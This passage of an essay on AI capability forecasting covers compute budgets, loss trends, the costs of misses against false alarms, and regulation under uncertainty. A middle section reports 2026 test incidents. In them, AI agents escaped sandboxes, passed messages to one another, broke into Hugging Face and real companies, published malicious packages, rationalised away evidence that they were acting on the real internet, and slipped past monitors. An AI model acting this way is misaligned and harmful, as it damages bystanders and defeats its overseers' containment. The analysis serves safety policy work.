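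### Computation while answering, and the tester's effort

The same trained model can do more if it has longer to work. An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches, check its results, recover from mistakes, or start again several times. AISI measured the effect by running models on the same tasks with different token budgets. It estimated the best models' 80% time horizon on its short cybersecurity tasks, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

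Suppose a company's rules require extra safeguards at a horizon of 8 hours. For the same model, with the same training compute, a tester with the smaller budget would conclude that it falls well short of that threshold, and a tester with the larger budget would conclude that it is well past it.

AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter for safety. One of AISI's simulated networks, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model managed it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens.

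Capping tokens makes models look less capable, and it also makes progress look slower because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who extends the low-budget trend will underestimate next year's models by even more than today's.

More computation doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and help little when feedback is weak. Newer models also did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. An investor planning a medical product shouldn't assume it will see the gains that AISI found in hacking.

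The cost of the extra computation matters too. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* suggests that the version of o3 OpenAI demonstrated in December 2024 was GPT-4o with more training after pretraining. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI, the December version used about 100 times as much computation as the version released in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project thinks it was too expensive to sell. The December result was the relevant one for a regulator worried about a wealthy attacker, but it would have been a false alarm for a business that expected to buy that performance at an ordinary price.

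Testers can also improve results by giving a model better tools, better instructions and software that organises its work, which they call *elicitation*. In early 2025, Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* made two sets of forecasts for tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research, one for agents with little elicitation and one for carefully optimised agents. Apollo called the low-elicitation forecast "a conservative estimate", but a safety officer who relies on it is more likely to underestimate what agents can do. That risk depends on how much elicitation a forecast assumes and whether the people who will use the model are likely to do more.

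### The loss series from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss should measure only the gains from pretraining. Pachocki's article gave the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

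Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models by date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, the sevenfold increase mentioned earlier. METR estimates that the rate of decline increased by a factor of four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

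Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4 scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.2 about 152, and nearly all of that gain came from something that pretraining loss doesn't capture.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Ivanov reports one of his objections, that recent models train on more code. If so, their loss on code could fall quickly while their ability to predict other text improves much less. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but allows that it might be, since OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small.

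OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Splitting text into fewer, longer tokens tends to raise the loss per token, which could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat. That would exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but one change of tokenizer in 2024 can't explain a steep fall in 2026.

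Ivanov tested the objection about code on the downloadable models. He measured their loss on three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), all of it newer than the models' training data. The three measurements rose and fell together, and his main result hardly changed whichever one he used. These findings make Ord's explanation less likely in general, but they can't rule it out for OpenAI, whose training data and test code are private.

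Anthropic's losses are a partial check on OpenAI's. METR thinks they also fell faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear, partly because they had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's were flat. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the slopes are comparable, not the levels. Anthropic's apparent acceleration makes it harder to dismiss OpenAI's as a quirk of its test set, but Anthropic's earlier declines suggest that the factor of seven is due in good part to OpenAI's slow years.

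A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), goes further in *gw's Shortform* and argues that the break mostly reflects catching up. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If that is right, the rate since February is temporary, and anyone who extends it for several years will overestimate future models. Cotra and Denain's chart doesn't show whether gw is right, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

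So far the faster fall in loss has no clear counterpart in test scores. Techkoll reports that METR found no break at that point in either its own index or Epoch AI's. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between this skill and better pretraining. A forecaster could have gone wrong in either direction. By extending the 2022–2025 trend, they would have predicted losses that were too high in 2026, but by putting the new losses into an old formula for converting loss to scores, they might well have predicted scores that were too high.

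### Which way past forecasts missed

The best evidence for a general tendency to underestimate is that progress has sped up, since a straight-line forecast will be too low if the true trend bends upwards. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the later of two successive two-year periods, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It also found a 40% acceleration from October 2024 in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI then compared how well different curves predicted later models. A separate line for reasoning models, two to three times as steep as the line for other models, did best on three of four measures.

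Few people have scored forecasts systematically, but in one early contest forecasters also tended to underestimate progress. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised a competition to predict the best scores on four benchmarks by June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, his review of the results, reports that forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on only one of the four benchmarks, which tested recognition of images altered to fool the model. Forecasters could use any evidence they liked, so the results reflect judgements about AI in general, not just forecasts from training compute, and they cover only one year.

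GPT-4.5 is the clearest case on the other side. Its loss of 0.876 was lower than o3's, so a ranking by loss would have put it first, but it scored 137 against o3's 149. Ho and colleagues place it slightly below o1-mini, a much smaller reasoning model. The extra pretraining did have some effect, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But it would have been wrong to assume that reinforcement learning had helped GPT-4.5 and o3 equally.

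Epoch AI's fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses a programming test called WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. However, its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and so supply plenty of feedback for training. A forecaster who applied the faster trend to law or nursing could easily overestimate progress in those fields.

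Forecasters can also overestimate progress by counting the same speed-up twice. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the frontier trend by company and found that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anyone who saw both doublings in the news and multiplied them would expect four times the original pace, which the frontier as a whole never reached.

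Judging past forecasts also requires a reliable measure of what models can do, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that such abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Understanding AI, METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so forecasts of 10 and 50 hours would both be consistent with it.

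*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the times people took on the tasks behind these horizons. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Judging a forecast of METR's trend is therefore safer than judging a forecast of a particular model's horizon.

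Equal increases along a reliable trend may not reflect equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who assumed that progress would continue at the pace seen in the easier range would have overestimated later gains.

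This record supports correcting forecasts that rely on old relations between compute and ability, especially in coding and mathematics, but it doesn't justify raising every AI forecast. The correction should depend on what the original forecast left out.

### Correcting the forecast before adding a cost margin

If forecasters know that their method usually underestimates capability, they should correct for that regardless of how much harm each error would do. The correction makes the forecast more accurate, like adjusting scales that read two kilograms too light. Forecasters can then set a margin based on how much harm an overestimate or an underestimate would do.

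Return to the invented forecast in which the base-10 logarithm of the onset compute has a mean of 26.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose the forecaster based it on methods that are now a year old and expects efficiency to have risen sixfold since then. The mean should fall by 0.78, to about 25.7. With the same cost ratios as before, the figures become:

| | Uncorrected forecast (FLOP) | Corrected forecast (FLOP) |
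|---|---|---|
| Median onset compute | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Regulator's threshold (R = 9) | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Investor's minimum (R = 1/9) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

The correction lowers all three figures by a factor of six. It helps the investor as much as the regulator, because without it the investor would have paid for a training run six times larger than necessary. But the margins for unequal error costs still put the regulator's figure below the median and the investor's above it.

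On the corrected forecast, the ability has a 43% chance of appearing below the old threshold of 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold would suit someone who thinks a miss is only 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A regulator who skipped the correction might still feel safe with it because it is well below the old median, but an error that the forecaster could have fixed would have used up nearly all of that margin.

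Forecasters should base the size of the correction on their past errors. Suppose four of a forecaster's last five estimates of onset compute were too high, by 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 orders of magnitude, and the fifth was too low by 0.1. The average overestimate is 0.46 orders of magnitude, so the forecaster should lower the next estimate by about that much. With only five cases, this average has a standard error of about 0.2, and the forecaster should widen the distribution slightly to allow for it.

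Uncertainty about efficiency gains should also widen the forecaster's distribution. If the annual gain could be anywhere from threefold to twelvefold, the onset compute could fall by about 1 to 2.2 factors of ten over two years. Widening the distribution enlarges both cost margins without changing R.

Correcting for omitted capability can also count the same gains twice or move the forecast in the wrong direction. If the forecaster has already refitted the curve to this year's models, it includes last year's efficiency gains, and correcting for them again would produce false alarms. If the forecast starts from an unusually low pretraining loss and assumes the usual amount of reinforcement learning, as someone might have done for GPT-4.5, the forecaster could need to lower the capability estimate.

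A worried forecaster could still present extra caution as a correction for bias. One check is whether the forecaster would make the same change for a client with the opposite fear. A forecaster who lowers the onset estimate for the regulator because methods have improved should lower it for the investor too. If the forecaster would lower it only for the regulator, the change is a cost margin and belongs in the regulator's choice of R.

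## What a missed capability costs and what a false alarm costs

The regulator has to choose the cost ratio R however good the forecast is, and every ratio used for AI so far has been an assumption. In 2026, AI models being tested broke into real companies' computers, which gives some idea of what a miss can cost. Nobody has comparable evidence on the cost of false alarms about AI, but economists have studied US tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

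### Break-ins during the 2026 cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can hack, often by hiding secret text on a simulated network and telling the model to find it. They switch off many of the public version's safeguards to see what the model can do without them. This is safe only if the model can't reach the outside world.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to a test they had been given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for each other in a shared software store and found a route to the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private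 code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests all came from the same outside firm, and a configuration error had left them connected to the internet although the models were told they were not. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three of the cases. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it in the hour or so before the library removed it, and the model used credentials from one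 of them to get into a security company's systems. The third model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped after identifying the company as real.

AISI had a similar incident that July. In 10 of 122 runs of a single test, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

### How far underestimated capability was to blame

Underestimated skill played little part in Anthropic's cases. The models used basic techniques that nobody doubted they knew, such as exploiting weak passwords. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a task. Checks before release had not revealed how serious this behavior was.

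Anthropic's later experiments also point to the models' willingness rather than their ability. In a simulated version of the software library case, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also recreated OpenAI's incident but made the break-ins easy, so that skill would not matter. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a model trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. The models may have behaved better because they suspected a simulation, so the low rates are weaker evidence than the high ones.

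R should include only the harm that a correct verdict on capability would have prevented. That excludes most of the damage in Anthropic's cases, because the connection would still have been open even with a perfect forecast of Claude's hacking skill.

OpenAI's case is closer to a true miss. The company had tested its isolated environment and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company's hope that its findings would "help calibrate on what models are now capable of". The agents could do far more by sharing discoveries than any one of them could alone, so testing a single agent would have understated the danger. The test scores were also misleading. They suggested a limit on ability, because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI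 model, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198.

OpenAI probably could not have identified the model responsible from its training compute, because it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already knew well. OpenAI also made mistakes unrelated to forecasting. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand what that meant. OpenAI was also not running its monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

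These incidents show that a missed capability can cause harm before anyone has measured it. Developers run hacking tests because they don't know what a new model can do, but before the first test they must decide how securely to contain it. At that point, most of their evidence is a forecast based on training compute and earlier models.

Trying to avoid false alarms also contributed to the harm. Anthropic had classifiers (programs that flag dangerous activity) that would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but it doesn't use them in hacking tests because they flag so much of what the tests require. It had also left some exercises in good behaviour out of Mythos 5's training because there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake and doubts that the exercises caused the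 laziness.

### How long a capability can go unnoticed

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. The first two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The longer testers take to discover that they missed a capability, the more harm the miss can do.

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this delay. It takes METR's finding that time horizons double about every seven months and projects that trend from 2025 to 2030. It assumes that doubling a task's length doubles the cost of testing a model on it. An ideal test would include tasks that the current model completes anywhere from 10% to 90% of the time. Bova assumes that testers who can't afford the ideal test drop the hardest tasks first. The simulation sets the dangerous level at a task length of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

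Bova compared two ways of using the results. One is a weighted score, in which harder tasks earn more points and testers raise the alarm when the total passes a fixed threshold. The other fits an S-shaped curve to successes and failures to estimate the model's time horizon, as METR does. Both worked with nearly the full budget. On smaller budgets, alarms based on the weighted score came late and were increasingly likely not to come before 2030, while the fitted curve still detected the capability on time.

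Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and a model that has just become dangerous solves 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the tasks at each level. It earns 5.4 points, so testers set the alarm there. If they later drop the two hardest levels to save money but leave the alarm at 5.4, the same model earns 3.9 points and doesn't trigger it. A model would then need 90% of the remaining 6 points to trigger the alarm. If they drop the three hardest levels, only 3 points remain and no model can trigger it.

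The simulation probably overstates how well the fitted curve works, because Bova generated the successes and failures from curves of the same shape. Real tasks are less regular, as Fithian found for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. The warning about weighted scores is more reliable because it follows from simple arithmetic.

At METR's rate, a model released 14 months after the dangerous level was first reached can handle tasks four times as long. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, other developers could by then reach the original level with about an eighth of the compute. A regulator who notices the capability only then may have to deal with many more companies.

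### Harm that nobody can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it or shut it down when someone discovers a dangerous ability. It loses that control if someone steals the model's weights (its trained parameter values) or if it publishes them. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and run the model for years. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which it could do only because it still controlled them.

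Suppose criminals using a dangerous model do as much harm each month as one false alarm. If the developer hosts the model and corrects its mistake after two months, a miss does twice the harm of a false alarm (R = 2), and precautions are worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 33%. If the weights have leaked and defenders need two years to adapt, R is 24 and the threshold falls to 4%. But if criminals could have got an equally capable open model after six months anyway, only the first six months of harm count, so R is 6 and the threshold is 14%.

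The last case may be realistic. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. That would reduce the harm any single developer can prevent, though a six-month delay may still give companies time to repair their software.

A developer that withholds a model's weights can also publish them later if further tests find no dangerous capability, but it can't take back published weights if the tests do find one. That is a good reason to be more cautious about publishing weights than about offering the same model as a service. It is a weaker reason for restrictions that nobody plans to review, because no later decision would use the new evidence.

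### What false alarms cost

Developers' responses to the incidents show how much expense and delay caution can cause. OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several weeks without the riskier parts of reinforcement learning. Earlier in the year the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. These were responses to real problems, but the same measures would cause as much expense and delay after a false alarm.

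The public also loses when a useful model arrives late, though few people will ever know what they missed. If a harmless model would save a million people an hour each per week, and an hour is worth $30, a two-week delay costs them $60 million and a one-year delay costs about $1.6 billion.

Some of the costs of a false alarm fall hardest on small developers. If mandatory testing costs $2 million per model, it adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. Some small companies will give up or sell to larger rivals, and the market may stay concentrated even after the regulator admits its mistake. Exempting small training runs avoids much of this, which is partly why compute thresholds are appealing.

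False alarms are especially harmful for open models. A company that sells access to a model can block its answers about hacking and leave the rest available. A developer that publishes weights can't enforce such a limit, so a rule against dangerous capabilities may stop it from publishing at all. Researchers who need to study a model's internal workings, and companies that want to adapt one or keep their data on their own computers, would then lose access to the whole model. Misses are also especially harmful for open models, because a developer can't take back weights it has published.

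### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the available forecasts don't give governments good enough reasons to impose such costs. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't depend on controversial beliefs they could reasonably reject. This matters most when a policy's costs are large and fall unevenly, as in their example of restricting open models.

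They then look for a justification in estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. The top quarter of the AI experts gave estimates of 12% or more, at least 100 times as high as those from the bottom quarter of the forecasters.

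A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. Under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show with 95% confidence that the other is better. The same rule heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens, so uncertain forecasters have a reason to choose the high end of their range. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that advocates of restrictions carry the burden of proof. They warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which a large enough imagined loss justifies almost any sacrifice.

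Their argument casts more doubt on R than on forecasts of capability. They accept that people can usefully forecast benchmark scores, because the results arrive soon enough to check. But a regulator who includes catastrophe in the cost of a miss must multiply the harm of the catastrophe by the chance that the miss would lead to it. If estimates of that chance differ by a factor of 100, one regulator may arrive at an R of 9 and another at 900. The first would act at a probability of 10% and the second at about 0.1%, and no evidence now available could settle which is right.

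A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary. They recommend policies that work across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

The more burdensome a policy is, the stronger the evidence for it should be. The 2026 incidents are enough to justify secure test environments and live monitoring, since those measures impose a fairly small burden and the kind of harm they prevent has already happened. The incidents can't justify a ban on open models, because no open model was involved and the damage was limited. A case for a ban has to rely on forecasts of much worse harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a better explanation is reasonable in that case.

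### What tornado warnings show

False alarms may also make people ignore later warnings. The best evidence comes from US tornado forecasting. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, report that forecasters issue warnings for about seven in ten tornadoes and that about three in four warnings are false alarms. Forecasters who warn at those odds treat a missed tornado as at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

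In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm rates, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. They calculated that the weather service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms, because the effects on casualties would about cancel out.

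Lim and colleagues found no such effect. In 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States and compared the answers with each county's record of false alarms over the previous five years. The actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other precautions. Most people didn't know the rate and believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

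Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which matter more than what people remember doing, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their model didn't account for. Lim and colleagues asked people directly about their behaviour, but about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study. They also cite an earlier survey of 804 people in which false alarm rates did predict behaviour. The effect on trust is plausible but not established.

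Forecasters have nevertheless acted on it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that they had raised their threshold for warnings and were missing more tornadoes as a result. Simmons defended the change, arguing that tornadoes are more likely to kill people where false alarms are common.

The time people spend sheltering is easier to measure. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* (Sutter and Erickson, 2010) estimated that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion annually. That values each person-hour at only about $11.50, but the total was large because warnings then covered whole counties. *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter, 2010) put the total cost of US tornadoes, including casualties, damage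 and sheltering, at $4.6 billion a year. On these figures, sheltering may have cost more than the casualties and damage.

Cho and Kurdzo (2019), in *Monetized Weather Radar Network Benefits for Tornado Cost Reduction*, found that present-day warnings still have a net benefit of about $1.9 billion a year, after subtracting the cost of sheltering from the value of the casualties prevented. They attributed $732 million of this to a change in 2007, when forecasters began to warn only the area in a storm's path instead of whole counties. AI regulators could similarly restrict only a model's dangerous function, where possible, instead of delaying the whole model.

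Official warnings about AI models would be rarer than tornado warnings and would go mainly to companies with lawyers and engineers, not to the public. A closer parallel is Anthropic's use of automated monitors to flag flawed training exercises. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed exercises stayed in training longer than they should have.

### Who pays for each error

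The people who decide how cautious to be often don't pay for the error they risk.

| | Cost of underestimating a model | Cost of overestimating it |
|---|---|---|
| Bystanders, such as Hugging Face | Stolen data and repairs | Little, beyond later access to useful tools |
| The developer | Investigations, paused work, lost trust | Extra testing and delayed sales |
| Users of open models | The same risks as other bystanders | Possibly the loss of the whole product |
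| Investors in data centres | Business lost to rivals who built more | Debt on buildings with too few customers |
| Officials | Public blame | Little blame, because the losses are hard to see |

Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained its tests. If a developer bears only a tenth of the harm from a miss but the full cost of a false alarm, its own R is 2 when the true R is 20. It will then take precautions only if it puts the probability of the capability above 33%, although the right threshold for society is about 5%. Officials may instead be too cautious, because they can lose their jobs over a disaster but seldom over a useful product that arrived late.

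Investors are committing trillions of dollars to data centres, but they chose to risk overestimating AI in the hope of profit. A regulator therefore has little reason to set a safety rule that favours them over bystanders, who did not choose the risk they bear.

### When a miss is not the worse error

A missed capability does less harm when people can reverse its effects quickly. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. A fast response limits the harm but doesn't erase it, since nobody can make a stolen database secret again. False alarms also do less harm when people can reverse the response quickly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause that ends the same afternoon does little harm, so the company can tolerate many mistaken ones. Mistakes are harder to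 tolerate when the response is a law that takes five years to repeal.

Missing a dangerous capability also matters less if the safeguards would have prevented little of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit whether or not the model is dangerous, a dangerous model without it does 50 units of harm, and the safeguard prevents a share e of that harm. The safeguard is worth using when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(50 × e). This threshold is 2% for a perfect safeguard and 20% for one that prevents a tenth of the harm. A safeguard that prevents less than a fiftieth of the harm isn't worth using even if the model is certain to be dangerous.

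Real safeguards vary in effectiveness by about that much. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, a classifier that screens each action would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the internal research model's. A separate monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the victims as simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was hidden. A regulator who requires the wrong safeguard therefore takes on the burden of caution but gets little protection.

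Many small false alarms can also add up to more than one rare disaster. Suppose that a regulator screens 1,000 models a year and one of them is dangerous. Overlooking it costs $200 million more than catching it, and each false alarm costs $1 million, so a miss is 200 times as bad. The regulator can choose a cautious rule, a moderate rule or no screening:

| Rule | Chance of catching the dangerous model | False alarms | Cost of false alarms | Expected cost of a miss | Total |
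|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 300 | $300 million | $20 million | $320 million |
| Moderate | 50% | 50 | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| No screening | 0% | 0 | 0 | $200 million | $200 million |

The cautious rule is worse than doing nothing if a miss costs little. Compared with the moderate rule, it adds $250 million in false-alarm costs and raises the chance of catching the dangerous model by 40 percentage points, so it is the better of the two only if a miss costs more than $625 million. Someone who expects a miss to cost $10 billion should prefer the cautious rule, because its expected total cost is $1.3 billion, against about $5 billion for the moderate rule.

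That advantage depends on people continuing to take the warnings seriously. If 300 false alarms a year lead companies to ignore half of all warnings, the cautious rule stops the dangerous model only 45% of the time. If companies still heed every warning under the moderate rule, that rule stops it 50% of the time with far fewer false alarms, which makes it the better rule no matter how harmful a miss is.

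## Deciding when neither the odds nor the costs are known

To work out a cost margin, a regulator needs a probability distribution for the onset compute and a value for the cost ratio R, and experts often can't agree on either. Suppose their estimates of the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability range from 2% to 30%, and their estimates of R range from 2 to 200. The threshold for treating the model as dangerous, 1/(1 + R), then ranges from 33% down to 0.5%. Even the 30% estimate is too low to justify precautions if R is 2, and even the 2% estimate is high enough if R is 200.

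Treating every possibility as equally likely gives different results depending on how the forecaster lists the possibilities. Suppose the onset compute lies between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The chance that it is above 10²⁶ is 91% if every number of FLOP in that range is equally likely, but 50% if every order of magnitude is equally likely.

Economists speak of *Knightian uncertainty* when people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that the pure form is rare. Regulators more often face what he calls bounded uncertainty, in which they know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 1% to 5%. A range can be enough to make a decision. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having even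 at the low end. The decision is harder when the range includes the break-even point.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that, for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities. It recommends that people systematically invent catastrophic scenarios and that analysts then estimate the losses and probability of each. This adds events to the list but can't complete it, and formal decision rules cover only the outcomes listed.

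### Reporting a range

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) connects the philosophers' debate about inductive risk to a branch of economic statistics called *partial identification*. A quantity is partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. Manski recommends reporting the range and choosing a policy that does reasonably well across it.

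His simplest case is missing data. Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of 200 large models can break into a company's network. Developers have tested 120 of them, and 36 succeeded. The other 80 might all fail or all succeed, so the share lies between 18% and 58%. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the models are untested. Including more models won't narrow the range if 40% of them are also untested.

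Assumptions can narrow the range. If the untested models resemble the tested ones, the share is 30%, but developers may have avoided testing the models that worried them. A weaker assumption, that the untested models succeed at most twice as often as the tested ones, gives a range of 18% to 42%. Stronger assumptions lead to stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

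Scaling extrapolations can work the same way. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) studies decisions that assume only a limit on how steep an unknown curve can be. Suppose the largest model tested so far used 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 40% on a hacking test. Suppose also that scores never fall with scale and rise by at most 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP must then score between 40% and 55%, and one trained with 10²⁶ between 40% and 70%. If 60% marks real competence, the forecaster can rule it out at 10²⁵ but not at 10²⁶.

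This result depends mostly on the assumed limit of 15 points, and some abilities have improved more abruptly than that. If the true limit is 25 points, the forecaster can't rule out competence even at 10²⁵. But readers can see this assumption and argue about it, which is harder when the forecaster publishes only a best-fitting curve.

Manski warns against "incredible certitude", his term for exact predictions that rest on weak foundations. One form is "wishful extrapolation", which he defines as using untenable assumptions to extrapolate. A forecaster does this by extending a scaling law two more orders of magnitude on the assumption that training methods will stay the same, when they are already changing. Another form is "dueling certitudes", in which experts make different assumptions and publish contradictory predictions, each as if it were certain. Two forecasters would be doing this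 if they fit the same five runs with different loss floors and each published only one curve. Manski also rejects the common habit of choosing the simplest theory that fits, because he knows of no good reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

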